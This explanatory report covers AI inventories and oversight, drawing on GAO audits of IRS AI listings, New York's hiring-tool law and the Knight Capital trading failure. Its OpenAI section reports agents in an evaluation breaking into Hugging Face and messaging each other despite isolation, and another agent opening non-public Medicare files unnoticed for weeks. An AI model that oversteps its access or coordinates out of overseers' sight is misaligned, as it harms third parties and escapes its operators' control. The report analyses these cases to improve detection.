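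The totals also depend on definitions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Over the same period, the totals fell at the Department of Energy and NASA. Officials there said this was because the new instructions defined research and development more clearly.

### What the tax agency's list left out

A later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did look for missing systems. Auditors read documents and interviewed officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS's internal inventory had grown from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025.

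The auditors found that the list left out AI that came through contractors such as ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities partly with biometric technology. The officials responsible for the ID.me contract hadn't known that the company used AI. The list also omitted tools that the IRS's criminal investigators use to gather information online. After the auditors asked about these tools, the investigators planned to add seven entries.

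More AI systems may be missing from the IRS's inventory, because the agency had not examined thousands of contract documents. It had bought AI software that can search such documents and had listed it in the inventory, but in May 2025 its procurement staff had no plans to search existing contracts for AI. GAO did not estimate how many systems were still missing.

Even the systems the IRS did list often appeared late. At least 70 entered the inventory months or years after work on them began. The IRS started work on a tool to identify possible insider threats in November 2022 and listed it in June 2025, 31 months later. Officials blamed some of the delays on changes in what they had to report. For example, the federal instructions covered every regression model in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024.

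The audit also found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. The IRS stopped checking the quality of each entry in early 2025, after staff cuts, and by May it was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a department. Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. That is reasonable for low-risk systems, but only if someone knows which systems those are.

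The audit gives a rare example of how a good list might save time and money. The IRS had at least six tools, from different vendors, that extracted data from paper tax forms, and two departments had each built a tool to analyse the same tax form. Officials said they might not have spent time and money on the newer of those two if they had known about the other sooner, but they gave no figure for the possible saving.

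### New York's hiring law and the choice of scope

Organisations that decide for themselves which systems a rule covers can easily leave some out. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year. They must also publish the results and notify candidates.

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Suppose the insurer hired in New York and gave a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%. The rules wouldn't cover the tool, but if the insurer reversed the weights, it would need an audit. The insurer would decide for itself whether the rules covered the tool, and wouldn't have to publish that decision.

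In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers without a published audit may have used no tool, used one outside the law's scope, or broken the law. An outsider can't tell which, so anywhere from zero to 373 of them could be violators. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

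Suppose 100 employers use screening tools, 70 of them decide that the law doesn't cover their tools, and 15 of the other 30 publish an audit. A regulator that counts only those 30 would report 50% compliance, even though only 15% of all the employers published an audit. No public record would show whether the 70 were right.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, then examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city's consumer department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors didn't establish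 that all 17 were violations, but the gap shows how much the number of cases found depends on who reviews the companies.

According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Complaints are unlikely to reveal many of these cases, since applicants often don't know a tool has screened them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

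The insurer can avoid this problem in its own inventory by also recording exclusions. Each time a team decides that a system needs no entry, it records the system's name and the reason on one line. These records let the insurer estimate how many systems it has wrongly left out. If there are 500 lines and somebody from another department checks 50 at random and finds five wrong, about 50 of the excluded systems probably belong in the inventory.

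### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The most detailed official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

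Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once it had filled an order.

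In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in the router. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the setting was safe only if Knight removed the old Power Peg code from every server. A technician updated only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails showing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. To fill 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of its own orders over 45 minutes. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

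Senior staff saw the positions grow as soon as the market opened. The positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven working servers. Power Peg was still on those servers, and it began to process orders there as well.

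Several ordinary checks could have prevented the failure or reduced the damage.

| Check | When it could have helped | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retest Power Peg after moving the counter, or delete it | From 2005 | No faulty code left to start |
| Have a second technician check all eight servers | Before 1 August | Finds the missed server |
| Treat the error emails as alerts | 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Gives staff up to 89 minutes to find the fault before trading begins |
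| Compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Soon after 9:30 | Stops the router after far fewer excess orders |
| Connect a position limit to the router | Once positions pass the limit | Stops the router whatever the cause |
| Tell staff when to disconnect a faulty system | Minutes after 9:30 | Reduces the loss and keeps the fault off the other seven servers |

The SEC says that either a second technician's check or acting on the emails could have prevented the failure. The check needed only one more person to look at eight servers. The automatic limit would have taken more work to build, but it would also have worked against faults that nobody had foreseen. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit on the account. The FCA found in 2025 that many of the British firms had the kind of control that Knight lacked.

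Knight needed a record of which version of the router ran on each server and which retired functions were still there. A list of systems wouldn't have helped, because Knight already knew it had the router. The insurer runs a similar risk if an old pricing model still supplies prices to its broker agent.

A quick shutdown could have saved most of the money, though it would not have prevented the failure. If the loss had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, at about $10 million a minute, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. The real loss grew less steadily, so this is only a rough estimate. The attempted repair also shows why staff should disconnect a system before they try to fix it. The earlier version they went back to contained the fault, even though going back often seems the safe choice.

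Before the failure, Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. This method could not identify missing controls, and the department had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The written description of Knight's trading systems and controls also had gaps. It left out one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had already had several erroneous trades. Reviewers had to spend much of their time correcting this document before they could evaluate any controls.

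Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

In the first case under its market access rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the failure cost.

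The order is strong evidence of how this failure happened, but it doesn't reliably show how often such checks prevent one. Other brokers may have skipped the second technician's review for years without harm. If a technician at another firm noticed and fixed a missed server, no regulator would have written an order about it.

### Two discoveries at OpenAI in 2026

Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, even if they didn't know what. OpenAI took much longer to learn about two incidents in 2026 that involved its own agents.

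Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, that its agents had probably been responsible.

The other incident took place in June, when an agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, between 32 and 91 days later, depending on the exact dates. Even the shortest possible delay was more than three times as long as in the Hugging Face case.

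The difference may arise because a break-in gives the victim a reason to investigate, while reading a file leaves it in place and gives the victim no such prompt. Two cases can't establish this, but the insurer has the same problem. Brokers would complain within a day if the broker agent stopped replying, but nobody outside the insurer would have a reason to call if the agent read strangers' claims histories and did nothing with them.

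A better inventory would probably not have solved the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had started those agents itself but did not know in time what they were doing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, yet they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Activity on that scale leaves plenty of evidence, but a company still needs a check that looks for it and a person who responds.

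### Companies that look harder find more

Surveys cover hundreds of companies, but that doesn't necessarily make them a better source than single incidents. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token Security paid for, found that 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving AI agents in the past year, while 68% claimed high visibility of their agents. These two figures alone don't show that visibility doesn't help.

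The number of incidents that companies report in a survey depends partly on how hard they look, as does the number of unknown agents they report, so more reported incidents don't necessarily mean worse oversight. Suppose two insurers each run 300 agents. One checks them closely, which cuts harmful failures from 20 a year to 10, and it notices eight of those. The other has 20 failures and notices four. The careful insurer would report twice as many incidents although it had half as many failures.

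The opposite result, with companies that claimed high visibility reporting fewer incidents, would be just as hard to interpret. Their oversight might be working, or they might be confident because they rarely look for incidents. The order of events also matters, because companies may buy monitoring software just after a leak, and a survey at the end of the year would then find that companies with such software had more leaks.

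Size causes a similar problem. A company with 5,000 agents will probably have more incidents than one with 50, and is also more likely to employ people to watch its agents. Researchers can compare incidents per agent instead, but only if the companies know how many agents they have, and many don't.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would vary the oversight but measure the results the same way for every agent. The insurer could randomly choose half of its roughly 300 agents for monthly review and keep the other half on the current schedule. At the end of the year, someone who didn't know which agents had received the extra reviews would check an equal number of runs from each half. That way, the agents with more reviews wouldn't look worse just because they had been watched more closely.

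Such a test could detect a drop in common faults but not in rare ones. Suppose 30% of agents normally have permissions they don't need, and monthly reviews cut that to 15%. About 120 agents in each group would give the insurer an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so its 300 agents would be enough. But suppose 4% of agents cause serious harm in a year, and the reviews cut that to 2%. The insurer would expect six serious cases in one half and three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 1,140 agents in each group. Several companies would have to run the test together and agree on what counts as serious harm.

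The IRS suspended its central reviews of AI projects in March 2025 and brought some of them back in February 2026. Researchers could study the effect of the reviews by comparing projects that started before, during and after the gap. But the agency also lost many of its AI specialists in 2025, and it would be hard to separate the effects of losing staff and suspending reviews.

No study seems to have measured whether companies with complete inventories suffer smaller losses than similar companies without them, whether having a named owner shortens an incident, or how much harm a registry prevents for each dollar it costs. The audits have counted missing entries and the surveys have counted reported incidents, but neither has linked missing entries to incidents.

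There is also no reliable figure for how long companies usually take to discover what their agents have done. An average of known incidents would be too short because it leaves out those that nobody has discovered yet. If OpenAI had calculated its average at the end of July 2026, it would have included the nine days taken to discover the Hugging Face incident, but not the Medicare files, which an agent had already opened without anyone having discovered it.
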